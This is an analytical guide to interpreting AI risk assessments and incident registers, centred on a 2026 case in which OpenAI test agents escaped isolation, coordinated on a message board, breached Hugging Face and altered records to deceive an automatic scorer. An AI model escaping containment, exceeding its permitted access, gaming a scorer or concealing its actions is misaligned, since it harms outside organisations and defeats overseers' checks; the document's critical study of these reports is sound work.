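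The findings on persuasion held up better under the same process. They rest on laboratory studies in which people say how much they agree with a claim, read AI-written text or talk to a chatbot, and then answer again. In one study of 76,977 people, AI shifted opinions on policy issues by about 12 percentage points. In another, which used trivia questions, AI shifted people's beliefs by 17 points, compared with 9 for human persuaders. The chapter concludes that AI is at least as persuasive as non-experts in experiments. It adds that the effect may be weaker outside the laboratory, because persuaders there must first get someone's attention and people hear competing views.

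The executive summary includes both halves of that conclusion. It specifies "experimental settings" and adds that real-world manipulation is documented but not yet widespread. The caveat about the studies was probably easier to include because it fits in two words, whereas the cyber contest needed a sentence or two of explanation.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes that extra training can make a model up to 51% more persuasive. This is a relative increase, not the share of the audience persuaded. A model that shifted opinion by 8 points before the training would shift it by up to about 12 points afterwards.

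### What "likely" means, with and without a scale

The IPCC has dealt with some of these problems by giving its authors two scales. The first is for **confidence**, which runs in five steps from very low to very high. To choose a step, authors judge how much good evidence there is (limited, medium or robust) and how far it agrees (low, medium or high). The other is for **likelihood**, the probability that something has happened or will happen, and its main terms have fixed meanings:

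| IPCC term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Bengio and colleagues use some of the same words without the numbers. In a table of cyber threats, they judge that AI is "very likely" to have contributed to the rise in phishing and deepfake fraud, and "likely" to have contributed to influence operations. They helpfully give reasons, such as that phishing is clearly within AI's abilities and several sources report criminals using AI for it. But a reader can't tell whether "likely" means 60% or 85%, or whether it would mean the same in the chapter on biology.

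This means an official cannot compare a "likely" harm in one chapter with a "likely" harm in another. If next year's edition changes "likely" to "very likely", readers cannot tell whether the experts learned something or a new writer preferred a stronger word. And nobody can check later whether the events the experts called likely happened about as often as the experts expected.

The most serious warnings are often the vaguest. The UN Panel writes that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Like "plausibly" in the OECD's definition of an AI hazard, "may" sets no minimum probability. The Straits Times kept the "may" in its headline, *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*. It opened the article by warning that there are no guarantees against catastrophic harm, which is close to a statement Bengio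 had made. This is true, but scientists can't give such a guarantee for many other technologies either, so the lack of one doesn't show how great the danger is.

The best argument against copying the IPCC's use of numerical probabilities is that readers would think they were based on knowledge that nobody has. Climate scientists have long temperature records and well-tested physical models, but there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to estimate a rate. A panel that gave a probability of "10–33%" might only be averaging its members' hunches.

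This is a good reason to leave out likelihoods for catastrophes, but not to leave out the confidence scale, which needs no probabilities. The evidence that criminals use deepfakes is plentiful and consistent, so experts could reasonably assign high confidence to that claim. The evidence on how common these crimes are comes mostly from incident records, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that experts agree on little about it, so confidence would be low. Labelling each finding with its confidence level would have made it harder to read "well-documented" as "widespread".

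The writers do give numbers when they have data, and these are more useful to a reader than a phrase like "substantial uncertainty". They estimate that the efficiency of AI algorithms improves about threefold a year, though the data are consistent with anything from twofold to sixfold. They also report a survey in which the median forecast was that AI would use 7.4% of US electricity by the end of 2030.

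### What the February Report had missed by December

A reader who opens the 2026 Report in December 2026 is looking at evidence that is at least a year old. Much of it is older, because the underlying studies took time too. Bengio told reporters in July that research on AI and jobs takes one or two years, during which the technology keeps improving. Several of the Report's statements were reasonable when the writers finished but are no longer safe to repeat:

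- **Mathematics.** The writers saw "promise" in a score of about 25% by OpenAI's GPT-5 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard unpublished problems. By the time of the UN Panel's report in July, the best score was 88%.
- **Long tasks.** In 2025, the best AI agents succeeded about half the time on software tasks that would take a person two and a half hours. The Panel cites research in which the length of such tasks doubles every four to seven months. At that rate the figure would reach 8 to 20 hours a year later, and the best agents now do often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.
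- **Use.** The Report's figure of at least 700 million weekly users had grown to more than a billion in the Panel's.
- **Cyberattacks.** The writers knew of no real attack that AI had carried out from start to finish. Nobody should repeat that without first examining the breach of Hugging Face that involved OpenAI's agents, the subject of a brief from the UN Panel in September.

Bengio and colleagues wrote that "current systems" lack the capabilities to escape human control. They meant the systems of late 2025, so an official who quotes the sentence today is making a claim about models that the researchers never examined.

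Old evidence can overstate the danger as well as understate it. The laboratory trial of novices, the most reassuring experiment on biological weapons, came out in 2026, too late to be included in the Report.

Other parts of the Report remain accurate. Victims of fraud are still reluctant to come forward, developers hold information that outsiders lack, and high test scores don't guarantee success in practice. Explanations of why something is hard to measure can hold for years, much longer than claims about what AI can do, which tend to go out of date within months. It therefore makes sense to judge how current a finding is by the date of its evidence rather than the Report's publication date, and to look for newer results before relying on any claim about capabilities.

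The UN Panel has a shorter delay, but its figures were still seven months old by December. Ressa said at the launch that May "already feels like a while ago". The next annual report will inform a meeting in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* web page. Between annual reports, the Panel can publish short briefs on urgent topics. Tony Oweke of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, points out that these are quicker partly because they face less scientific scrutiny. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke contrasts this with the IPCC, whose cycles last six to seven years and leave time for extensive review. An IPCC timetable would be too slow for AI, but the garbled 77% figure suggests that working faster makes errors more likely.

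### Disputes over scope, authorship and consensus

Both assessments leave out subjects, and readers could mistake these gaps for a lack of risk. The 2026 Report contains little evidence on biased hiring software, for example, because it concentrates on frontier risks. Its stated reasons are that uncertainty is greatest there and that the UN Panel covers the wider social effects. This division of labour is sensible as long as officials read both. They would still need to look elsewhere for an assessment of military AI, which governments excluded from the Panel's mandate. The Panel interprets this exclusion as also covering chemical and biological misuse where it concerns the military, which could leave out cases like the biological research involving a military institution that Anthropic disclosed.

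The American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank that favours free markets, has questioned whether the UN Panel is meant to produce the best research on AI safety or to spread the benefits of AI more evenly. It also doubts that unpaid experts from poorer countries can spare the time, which could lower the quality of the work. Judging by the number of applicants, the Panel seems to have had no trouble finding willing people, though applying takes less time than serving. A broad membership can also improve the science. The Panel found that research on AI's effects comes mainly from rich, English-speaking settings, and experts who all worked in those settings would be less likely to notice what it leaves out.

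The Panel's membership has drawn complaints. Oweke notes that four of its 40 members have their main jobs at large US technology companies, some of which have faced accusations of suppressing unfavourable research by their own staff. Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert whom Russia had nominated, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The UN answers that members disclose their interests and represent only themselves. Disclosure lets readers look for bias but doesn't remove it. However, a panel with nobody from the companies would know less about systems that only the companies can fully inspect.

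Readers can also easily overestimate how many experts stand behind the 2026 Report. Inside Privacy, a legal blog, described it as "authored by over 100 AI experts". The confusion starts in the Report itself, where one page describes a writing team of over 30 and another includes the advisory panel in a writing team of over 100. The panel gave only technical feedback. The list of its members is evidence that they had a chance to object, but it doesn't show that they agree with every finding.

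A requirement to agree keeps disputed claims out of a report, whether they are alarming or reassuring. Critics of consensus worry that this leaves only claims nobody objects to. Ressa agrees, and concludes that because 40 scientists who must agree will move towards the centre, the report is "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". That follows only if every omitted claim was alarming. Bengio said at the same event that some researchers believe AI progress has reached a plateau, a view for which he said there was no evidence. A member who held that view would have had just as much trouble getting it into the text.

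Before the Panel existed, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested a way round this using notes of dissent, and approval of the final report by a two-thirds majority if an advisory council could not reach consensus. Dissenting notes would let officials see whether a claim was missing because the evidence was poor or because a few members held out. Governments could also quote them in support of what they already wanted to do. That drawback seems acceptable, since the Panel's mandate is to document disagreements as well as consensus.

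Some people want the scientists to recommend policies. At the launch, an AFP reporter pointed out that the IPCC had spent decades describing climate change without getting governments to do enough about it. Bengio replied that facts and preferences differ and that "when they mix, the truth gets distorted". He said that he and Ressa both take part in policy debates, but not in their role on the Panel. The public may not notice this distinction. The UN Secretary-General introduced the report by telling governments "do not wait", and The National wrote that the report itself had "urged" them to strengthen international cooperation.

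The two assessments also share people and sources, so officials may be wrong to treat them as independent confirmation of each other. Bengio leads one and co-leads the other, and two more members of the Panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers on the 2026 Report. The Panel cites that Report for its account of the evidence dilemma and for the claim that assurances of safety depend largely on developers' goodwill. A finding that appears in both assessments may rest on a single study, which officials can check in the references.

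## Reading one incident several ways: the 2026 OpenAI–Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The UN Panel devoted its first short brief to the breach and presented it as a warning about losing control of AI. Other experts agree with the Panel about most of the facts but see a familiar security failure, or careless corporate conduct that the Panel has mistaken for a problem with the AI itself.

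### What happened and who disclosed it

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI agents can attack software. Each agent is supposed to break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data as proof. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company used fewer safeguards than in its public products to measure what the models could do. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to message one another, get online and enter other companies' systems. Agents running a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release did most of this.

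METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the breach with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the attackers were a small minority, though many of the others may never have seen the messages. The vast majority of the agents active on the improvised message board on the afternoon of 11 July took part in the attack.

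The main dates come from OpenAI's account and from Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*:

- **Late May:** An OpenAI team saw agents leaving messages and using the internet without permission. The leaders who handled the next problem did not know about the message board or why it mattered.
- **4–8 July:** The agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests.
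- **11–13 July:** The attack on Hugging Face reached its peak.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face publicly disclosed an intrusion.
- **17 July:** OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data.
- **19–21 July:** A security alert led OpenAI to its own agents. It linked them to the breach on 20 July and announced this the next day.
- **29 July:** Hugging Face published a technical account.
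- **26 August:** OpenAI and METR published their reports.

The known damage was limited. Scientific American quotes Hugging Face as saying the intruder reached "several credentials" and "a limited set of internal datasets". The company found no sign that anyone had altered its public models. *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, by the security company Recorded Future, adds that the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets, apparently related to ExploitGym or a similar test. Agents running a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, copied some private test data into a public dataset. One agent also took over part of a customer's application hosted by another cloud company, Modal.

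The agents had much more access than this damage suggests. OpenAI's summary mentions full control of one Hugging Face server, but its timeline records administrator-level or similar access across several groups of servers. The breach is an AI incident because it caused harm, and the OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) labels it one. It was also a near miss for any worse harm that access would have allowed.

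The public has much better evidence for this breach than for the Claude Code campaign. Hugging Face reported the intrusion before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, and outsiders have since read many of the agents' records.

Those outsiders, however, worked under constraints. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at events from 7 to 13 July, using data the company supplied. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though METR says the report notes any important removals. The investigators had over a thousand very long transcripts, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents they call "often-unreliable". They did not check the claims in OpenAI's own report.

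The two reports differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI considers a primary driver to be the agents' attempts to look up solutions online. METR found that within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the required answers. According to METR, they then broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, which their messages described as checking *how* an agent had obtained its answer. The scorer did not check this, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

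A summary can easily lose this difference. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, list METR's findings but describe the attack as an attempt "to obtain the answers". Looking up answers lets a model skip the work, whereas interfering with the scorer undermines the method people use to find out what a model has done. METR's account is therefore more worrying, and it is closer to the one the UN Panel adopted.

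### How the UN Panel interprets the breach

The Panel published its brief on 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly. In Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the press release for the brief, Bengio names three conditions that researchers have long thought could lead to loss of control:

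1. an AI system has a **misaligned goal**, one that conflicts with what people intended;
2. it has the **capability** to pursue that goal;
3. its **environment** allows it to.

Bengio says that all three came together "in a real system, not a laboratory". Hugging Face's systems were real, but the agents were in a research test with reduced safeguards, and OpenAI had instructed them to attack software. The breach therefore provides little evidence about how an agent without such instructions, such as one that manages a company's calendar, would behave.

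Some of the statements by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI are reports of fact. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a web page that summarises the brief, states that agents got round restrictions, communicated across runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, and compromised parts of both companies' systems. No human directed the individual steps. The Panel took these facts from the company disclosures and METR's report and did not investigate the breach, so they are as reliable as those sources.

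The Panel then infers that the agents were misaligned rather than mistaken, in a passage quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*. A system that makes mistakes because it lacks knowledge will usually improve as developers make it more competent. But if its actions consistently serve a goal that conflicts with the user's intentions, greater competence can make the problem worse. The Panel calls the breach "a documented example" of the second kind of failure because the agents collectively pursued a goal nobody had assigned, to cheat on the test and hide the evidence.

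Part of this inference is well supported. Random errors would not lead hundreds of agents to divide up work, share discoveries and continue for days. METR also found that some agents put their own tasks at risk by running experiments to gather information for the group.

The evidence on concealment is narrower than the Panel's wording suggests. In the press release, the Panel warns that current training can lead agents to "conceal their actions", which a reader might take to mean hiding them from the people in charge. METR describes agents that researched ways to alter their own records to get past the automatic scorer. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained successful alterations, all of them small. An agent that can fool a scorer might also fool a human supervisor, but this evidence doesn't show that.

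The Panel also infers that training can produce such behaviour. OpenAI looked back at a training run that contributed to the research model and found that unauthorised communication and the rate at which agents probed their surroundings for loopholes both rose as training went on. This pattern is suggestive, but many things change during training, so the cause is unclear. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a better test proposed by METR, in which researchers remove parts of the training data and see whether the behaviour changes. METR did not run this test in its own review, which, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, covered a specific set of questions and was not a full investigation of the root cause.

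In the rest of the brief, the Panel projects how the same mechanisms could lead to more serious harm as agents become more capable, harder to monitor and better at finding loopholes. It calls the breach a warning of "one possible route" to loss of control. It does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when one might happen, but it does not treat the lack of an estimate as a sign of safety.

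The Panel also declines to treat the end of the activity as reassuring. That seems right, and the dates strengthen the argument. METR found that the attack on Hugging Face wound down after many agents' runs ended on 12 July, for reasons it could not establish. OpenAI's security alert came a week later. The company's response did stop the agents' later activity on its own systems, but it cannot take credit for ending an attack it did not know about. Even a prompt response would have shown only that people could stop these particular agents. By the same logic, one failure to contain agents doesn't show that people will fail to contain the next ones.

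Whether this was already a loss of control depends on the definition. The Panel uses the term for a situation in which humans "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system". OpenAI did not stop its agents for 11 days after the tests resumed on 8 July, but this does not show that it was unable to. It began shutting down the test runs on the day of the alert. OpenAI had lost control if "reliably" includes noticing in time that the agents need to be stopped, but not if it only means being able to shut them down.

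The three conditions are also matters of degree, so the presence of all three doesn't show how close the world came to something worse. In this incident they led to the theft of credentials and some data. A much more capable agent in a less restricted environment might do far more damage, but Bengio's statement would describe both cases equally well.

The press release is less cautious than the brief, which states its limits. It says that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", and Common Dreams repeated "unravelling" in its headline. One breach of a test with reduced safeguards is too little evidence for such a general claim.

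Some commentators go further than the Panel. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that, in her personal view, the breach was a major warning shot and "might be the last one we get". *'Warning shots' for AI*, published by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that considers AI the world's most pressing problem, concludes that people are losing control of AI agents and that a global catastrophe could follow within one to ten years. It concedes that the incidents so far have done no significant damage. The timeline is the charity's own judgement, and the Panel's brief does not give one.

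### The case for an ordinary security failure

The Panel accepts much of the main rival interpretation. In its press release, it writes that the "default interpretation and immediate lesson" is that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. The brief lists failures in network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response.

An OpenAI team saw warning signs about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. According to Forlini, OpenAI has admitted that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. Recorded Future found that the agents' techniques were largely familiar from attacks by humans, which suggests that familiar defences would have helped. An expert interviewed by Scientific American thought better planning could have limited the breach, though he did not know the details of OpenAI's setup.

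Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* concludes that the breach was a failure of safeguards in a research setting, not a sign that AI is about to take over. OpenAI makes a similarly reassuring claim in its technical report, that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the activity. That may be true, but OpenAI has an obvious interest in saying so, and METR did not examine the claim.

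Poor security explains how the agents could reach Hugging Face, but not why hundreds of them did so when their task was to attack a different target. The test's design may help explain this. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and METR considers some of the tasks impossible. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident, 93% were among those 198. OpenAI also let some agents work for far longer than its public products can. Tasks that may have had no solution, a great deal of time and a reward for passing could together produce this behaviour in an agent with no lasting aim beyond the test.

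Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take roughly this position. The two computer scientists had long doubted that capable AI would necessarily escape human control, but the Indian Express reports that the recent incidents have changed some of their views. They accept that companies have applied basic controls less well than they expected and that agents have become better at exploiting weak environments. But they point out that the agents were still trying to complete the tasks people had given them, that humans could intervene, and that there is little evidence of persistent goals.

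This disagreement with the Panel is partly about what counts as a goal. OpenAI assigned the goal of passing the test, but nobody assigned the goal of deceiving the scorer. The deception can be described as a bad means of pursuing the assigned goal or as a separate goal. The first description is a little harder to defend because, according to OpenAI's report, some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began collecting access and information that might be useful to the group.

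According to the Indian Express, a stronger claim of lost control would require agents that pursue their own goals, resist attempts to stop them, or repeatedly break through controls meant to contain them. OpenAI's repair in early July wiped the message board, and the agents rebuilt it within days. This doesn't meet the third condition, because the repair wasn't a serious attempt to contain them. The people who made it didn't know how the agents were using the board, and wiped it as a side effect. The agents also didn't copy themselves onto outside computers. *On the Loose* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, notes that the models kept running on OpenAI's systems throughout.

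Running the same model on the same tasks with proper isolation and monitoring would be a fair test of the two interpretations. If the agents stopped looking for ways out, or looked and found none, the security interpretation would gain support. If they found new ways out, the Panel's concern would look much stronger. Until someone runs that test, both interpretations are reasonable. The Panel's own account also depends on the security failure, which is the third of Bengio's three conditions.

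### The case for corporate misconduct

In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (2026), Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and Petter Ericson object to the Panel's whole approach, arguing that it describes a company's failure as a technical puzzle about machines. OpenAI gave its agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways to reach it and left the rules weak. They write that harmful shortcuts became the logical route in those conditions, and that the system did exactly what its makers had built it to do.

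They first ask why the Panel chose this case. It could have examined other incidents, but it picked one that involved agents and interpreted it in terms of loss of control. They think this makes agents look like a new category that needs new technical answers, and draws attention away from which company built the system and what incentives it had to be careful.

Their objection would be decisive if the Panel had used the breach to estimate how often agents misbehave, because an incident that experts chose for being striking cannot provide a rate. But one case is enough to show that something can happen, and few AI incidents have left such full records. The choice does affect priorities, because governments that read a first brief about losing control of agents may think that this is the most urgent AI problem, which the breach cannot show.

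The critics also object to the Panel's vocabulary. Tucker and colleagues quote the brief's disclaimer, in which the Panel describes words such as "goal", "seek", "cheat" and "try" as "shorthand for observable, goal-directed behavior". The Panel adds that these words do not imply humanlike minds, and it attributes the behaviour to companies' deliberate choices about training, testing and deployment.

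Tucker and colleagues think the Panel does not keep to this. They cite one passage in which agents "willingly" risked losing their reward to benefit the group, and another that compares the agents' written reasoning to motivated reasoning in people. They argue that the agents' reasoning is only a plausible continuation of the training data and the conversation so far, so nobody should treat it as a record of intentions.

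One way to test the objection is to remove the disputed words. "The agents cheated and tried to hide it" could become "the agents obtained answers by means the test did not allow, and altered some of the records of what they had done". The second sentence is longer but keeps all the facts an official needs, so "cheat" does little harm as an abbreviation. But "willingly" adds a claim about a state of mind, which no record of messages and commands can establish.

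One difficulty for the critics is that they, too, describe the agents as having "a fixed goal" and following a "logical route" to it. They use such terms because the behaviour is hard to explain without them. The agents' written reasoning also has some value as evidence, whether or not the agents have minds. In one extract OpenAI published, an agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", and the attack continued. A monitoring program could have flagged that sentence and alerted someone.

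Outsiders still can't judge exactly which instructions the agents broke. When OpenAI published its report, Forlini noted that it omitted the prompt its researchers gave the agents. Without the instructions, it is harder to assess the Panel's warning that agents can "knowingly violate safety instructions".

The words also affect whom the public blames. Petra Molnar, a lawyer and anthropologist, told The Indian Express that companies describe AI as autonomous and surprising when it causes spectacular harm, but as a tool somebody misused when the harm is mundane. She calls this "responsibility laundering". OpenAI's description of the breach as a "warning shot" for the world fits the first half of her account, since it is less embarrassing for OpenAI than calling the breach its own mistake. But OpenAI also published the signals its staff had missed, which it would have left out if it only wanted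 to shift the blame.

Some popular accounts have gone well beyond the Panel's brief. In a column that the Brussels university VUB republished, Ann Dooms says the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel presented the agents' message boards as three successive "AI civilisations".

Tucker and colleagues prefer to rely on legal liability. They argue that corporate misbehaviour already justifies action, without invoking a contested catastrophe. The brief discusses liability but notes the difficulty of proving causation, defining reasonable care and covering losses too large for one firm. Narayanan and Kapoor also want companies to answer for harm their agents cause, including during internal tests, so one can support this remedy without accepting the rest of the critics' argument.

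However, "misconduct" is a stronger charge than "failure". The published reports show that OpenAI missed warnings and tested capable agents with weak isolation. To call this misconduct, an official would also need to know what standard of care applied and whether OpenAI fell below it.

The critics doubt the Panel as well as the brief. In July, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complained in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the Panel had named its donors without giving amounts or conditions. They also noted that the Panel warns against relying on developers' self-assessments while drawing heavily on evidence from developers. This second criticism applies to the brief too, although Hugging Face's separate account makes it less serious. Four days after the brief appeared, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*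 that the Panel has close ties to donors who financed the AI companies it assesses. Those ties are a good reason to demand fuller disclosure, but they don't show that anyone influenced the brief, or in which direction.

The main claims about the breach differ greatly in how much evidence stands behind them:

| Claim | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, and no human directed the individual steps | Established | Both companies confirm the breach, and METR read the agents' records |
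| OpenAI missed earlier warning signs | Established | OpenAI admits it |
| The agents pursued a goal that nobody had assigned | Supported but disputed | Deceiving the scorer was nobody's instruction, but passing the test was |
| Training made the behaviour more likely | Supported but disputed | It rose during training, but no published experiment has isolated the cause |
| Ordinary security would have prevented the breach | Supported but disputed | The techniques were mostly familiar, but nobody has published a rerun with proper safeguards |
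| OpenAI was guilty of misconduct | Supported but disputed | The failures are clear, but the standard of care is not |
| The agents resisted attempts to shut them down | Not shown by this event | OpenAI began stopping the runs on the day of the alert |
| Agents often behave this way in everyday use | Not shown by this event | This was one hacking test with reduced safeguards |
| People will lose control of more capable agents, or will keep it | Not shown by this event | The Panel gives no probability or date, and the end of one attack proves neither |

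## Entering warnings and events in an incident register

Once an official has worked out what is known about a case, they have to record it where colleagues can search and count cases. Of the two best-known public registers, the OECD's automated AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor has at least ten entries covering the Hugging Face breach, while the AI Incident Database, which relies on human editors, has one.

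### How the OECD's monitor turns news into entries

The monitor searches the news for incidents and hazards, as the OECD defines them. It runs every day on events from the previous one to four days. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* sets out the steps:

1. **Collecting the news.** A news-monitoring service called Event Registry gathers articles from around the world and groups those about the same happening into an "event". The monitor takes only events that Event Registry has tagged with an AI topic, such as facial recognition or self-driving cars.
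2. **Filtering the events.** GPT-4o mini, a small language model from OpenAI, reads a summary of each event and discards those that seem irrelevant. A larger model, GPT-4o, then labels each remaining event an incident, a hazard or unrelated.
3. **Voting among the articles.** The models classify each article in the event from its own text, and the most common label wins. An event that started as an incident becomes a hazard if the models label two of its three articles as hazards. If no article qualifies as either, the event drops out.
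4. **Writing the entry.** Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, writes a title and summary and fills in details such as the type of harm, its severity, the country and who was affected. It works from three articles by different outlets, which the software picks by how highly each outlet ranks in its country.
5. **Grouping similar events.** The software converts each summary into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and finds the ten existing summaries closest to the new one. The o3-mini model then decides whether the new event belongs with any of them. If it doesn't, the monitor gains a new entry.

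The OECD does not mention anyone checking entries before they appear, and it warns that it does not verify the news reports behind them. Every entry carries a notice that its contents do not represent the OECD's official views. An official who writes that "the OECD has found" an incident overstates the entry's authority, because the label was applied by software and the OECD does not present it as an official finding.

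The vote in step 3 should correct some mistakes, because a short summary can mislead where the full article would not. If a model got one article in ten wrong and its errors were independent, it would get at least two out of three wrong only about 3% of the time. But articles about one event often repeat the same agency report, and the same models read all of them, so the errors will tend to coincide and the real improvement is probably smaller.

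The voting rule may also let in too many events. The OECD's description suggests that the models first set aside unrelated articles, and that only the incident and hazard labels count in the vote. If so, an event would stay in the monitor even if the models labelled one of its ten articles a hazard and the other nine unrelated.

According to the method page, the software analyses about 1,000 AI events a day and ends up with around 10 incidents or hazards, but a few lines later the page gives an average of 30 a day. *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*, a 2025 trade-press article, gives about 330 a month, or 11 a day, close to the lower figure. The higher figure might count events before the grouping step, or the OECD might have updated one sentence and forgotten the other. Using the higher figure instead of the lower one raises the estimated share of AI news that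 concerns harm from 1% to 3%.

The size of the intake is just as unclear. Event Registry processes over 150,000 *articles* a day according to the method page, but in its launch announcement the OECD described 150,000 *sources* and more than a million stories a day. There is, however, a firm count of the monitor's contents, which *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) put at 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in April 2026.

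The OECD's page on the method has the same text today as in a copy from September 2025, but it isn't a complete record of the method. It dates the current steps from November 2024, but OpenAI did not release o3-mini until January 2025. A fourth category, "complementary information", also appears in the models' explanations in entries from September 2025 onwards, but not on the page. This category seems to cover news about responses to incidents and about AI governance.

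Older machine-learning techniques produced the entries from before November 2024, and the OECD is still relabelling them. Someone comparing entries from different years therefore can't be sure whether a difference reflects a change in the events or in the labelling instructions.

### How a good filter can fill half a register with mistakes

Most AI news has nothing to do with incidents or hazards, so even a small error rate lets in a lot of irrelevant events. Suppose 1,000 AI events arrive in a day and 10 belong in the register. A filter that catches all 10 and wrongly admits 1% of the other 990 adds about 20 entries. About half of them don't belong there, even though the filter classified 99% of the events correctly.

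The result is very sensitive to the error rate:

| Share of irrelevant events the filter admits | Correct entries | Wrong entries | Share of entries that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | about 1 | 9% |
| 1% | 10 | about 10 | 50% |
| 2% | 10 | about 20 | 66% |

These error rates are invented, and the OECD's method page doesn't give the real ones. In the last row, 10 genuine events become 30 entries a day, but that is not evidence that such errors explain the difference between the OECD's two figures.

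Reviewers could catch most of the wrong entries by checking what the filter admits. At 15 minutes each, checking 20 entries a day would take one person five hours. Events the filter wrongly rejects are much harder to find, because they are hidden among about 980 others. If the filter missed one genuine event a day, a reviewer who read 50 randomly chosen rejects daily would find a missed event about once every 20 days. With little work, reviewers can therefore measure how many of the register's entries are wrong, but they will know much less about what it has left out.

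### Warnings that the monitor files as hazards

In November 2024, Yoshua Bengio warned that advanced AI could become uncontrollable and turn against humanity. The OECD's monitor lists the warning as *Yoshua Bengio Warns of Uncontrollable AI Dangers*, labelled "AI hazard", with five types of harm, including death and psychological harm. The model's explanation mentions an AI system's deceptive capabilities but no event in which a system deceived anyone.

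Three later OECD entries follow the same pattern. *Scientists and Nobel Laureates Warn of Catastrophic AI Risks, Urge Global Regulation*, from September 2025, is listed as a hazard even though the model's explanation describes the context as "speculative and hypothetical". The monitor added *AI Pioneer Yoshua Bengio Warns of Existential Risk from Advanced AI* a month later and *Warnings of AI Recursive Self-Improvement and Calls for Caution* in September 2026. The last covers statements by the UN and by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. These three entries and the earlier one all include death among the types of harm.

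There is a reasonable case for including warnings. The OECD's definition of a hazard covers a "circumstance" as well as an event, and companies developing systems they don't know how to control would be a circumstance that could plausibly lead to harm. The entries may also help officials who want to know what experts fear.

However, that circumstance exists whether or not anyone gives an interview about it, so a hazard count that includes warnings partly reflects how often well-known people talk to journalists. Two of the four entries record Bengio giving much the same warning eleven months apart. If he had spoken to ten newspapers in different weeks, the monitor might have added ten hazards while the danger stayed the same.

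The harm field makes this worse, because an analyst who searched it for "Physical (death)" without also checking the label would get these warnings mixed in with any real deaths. The entries are sourced warnings, but the monitor has no label for sourced warnings.

### Ten entries for one breach

The monitor's entries on the Hugging Face breach have the opposite problem. The software recorded a real event several times, apparently because new disclosures produced new entries. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* covers the first announcement. Another OECD entry adds that the attack lasted several days and that the FBI became involved. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* adds four more platforms, and the OECD's *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026) focuses on one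 of the other victims. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Autonomously Coordinate and Execute Cyberattacks on Hugging Face* covers the agents' message board.

This is partly because the monitor adds articles to an entry for only four days. The OECD warns that later articles are likely to become a separate event. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* notes that coverage of an incident can continue for months or years, and concludes that the four-day limit probably has a real effect on the monitor's counts.

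But the limit can't be the whole explanation. The entry about Modal's customer is from 28 July, and an entry added three days later names both Hugging Face and Modal. The grouping step should also have caught later repeats, because the OECD doesn't describe any time limit on the existing summaries that the software compares. Most likely the model was given several similar summaries and classified them as different events.

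Three more entries combine the breach with other cases:

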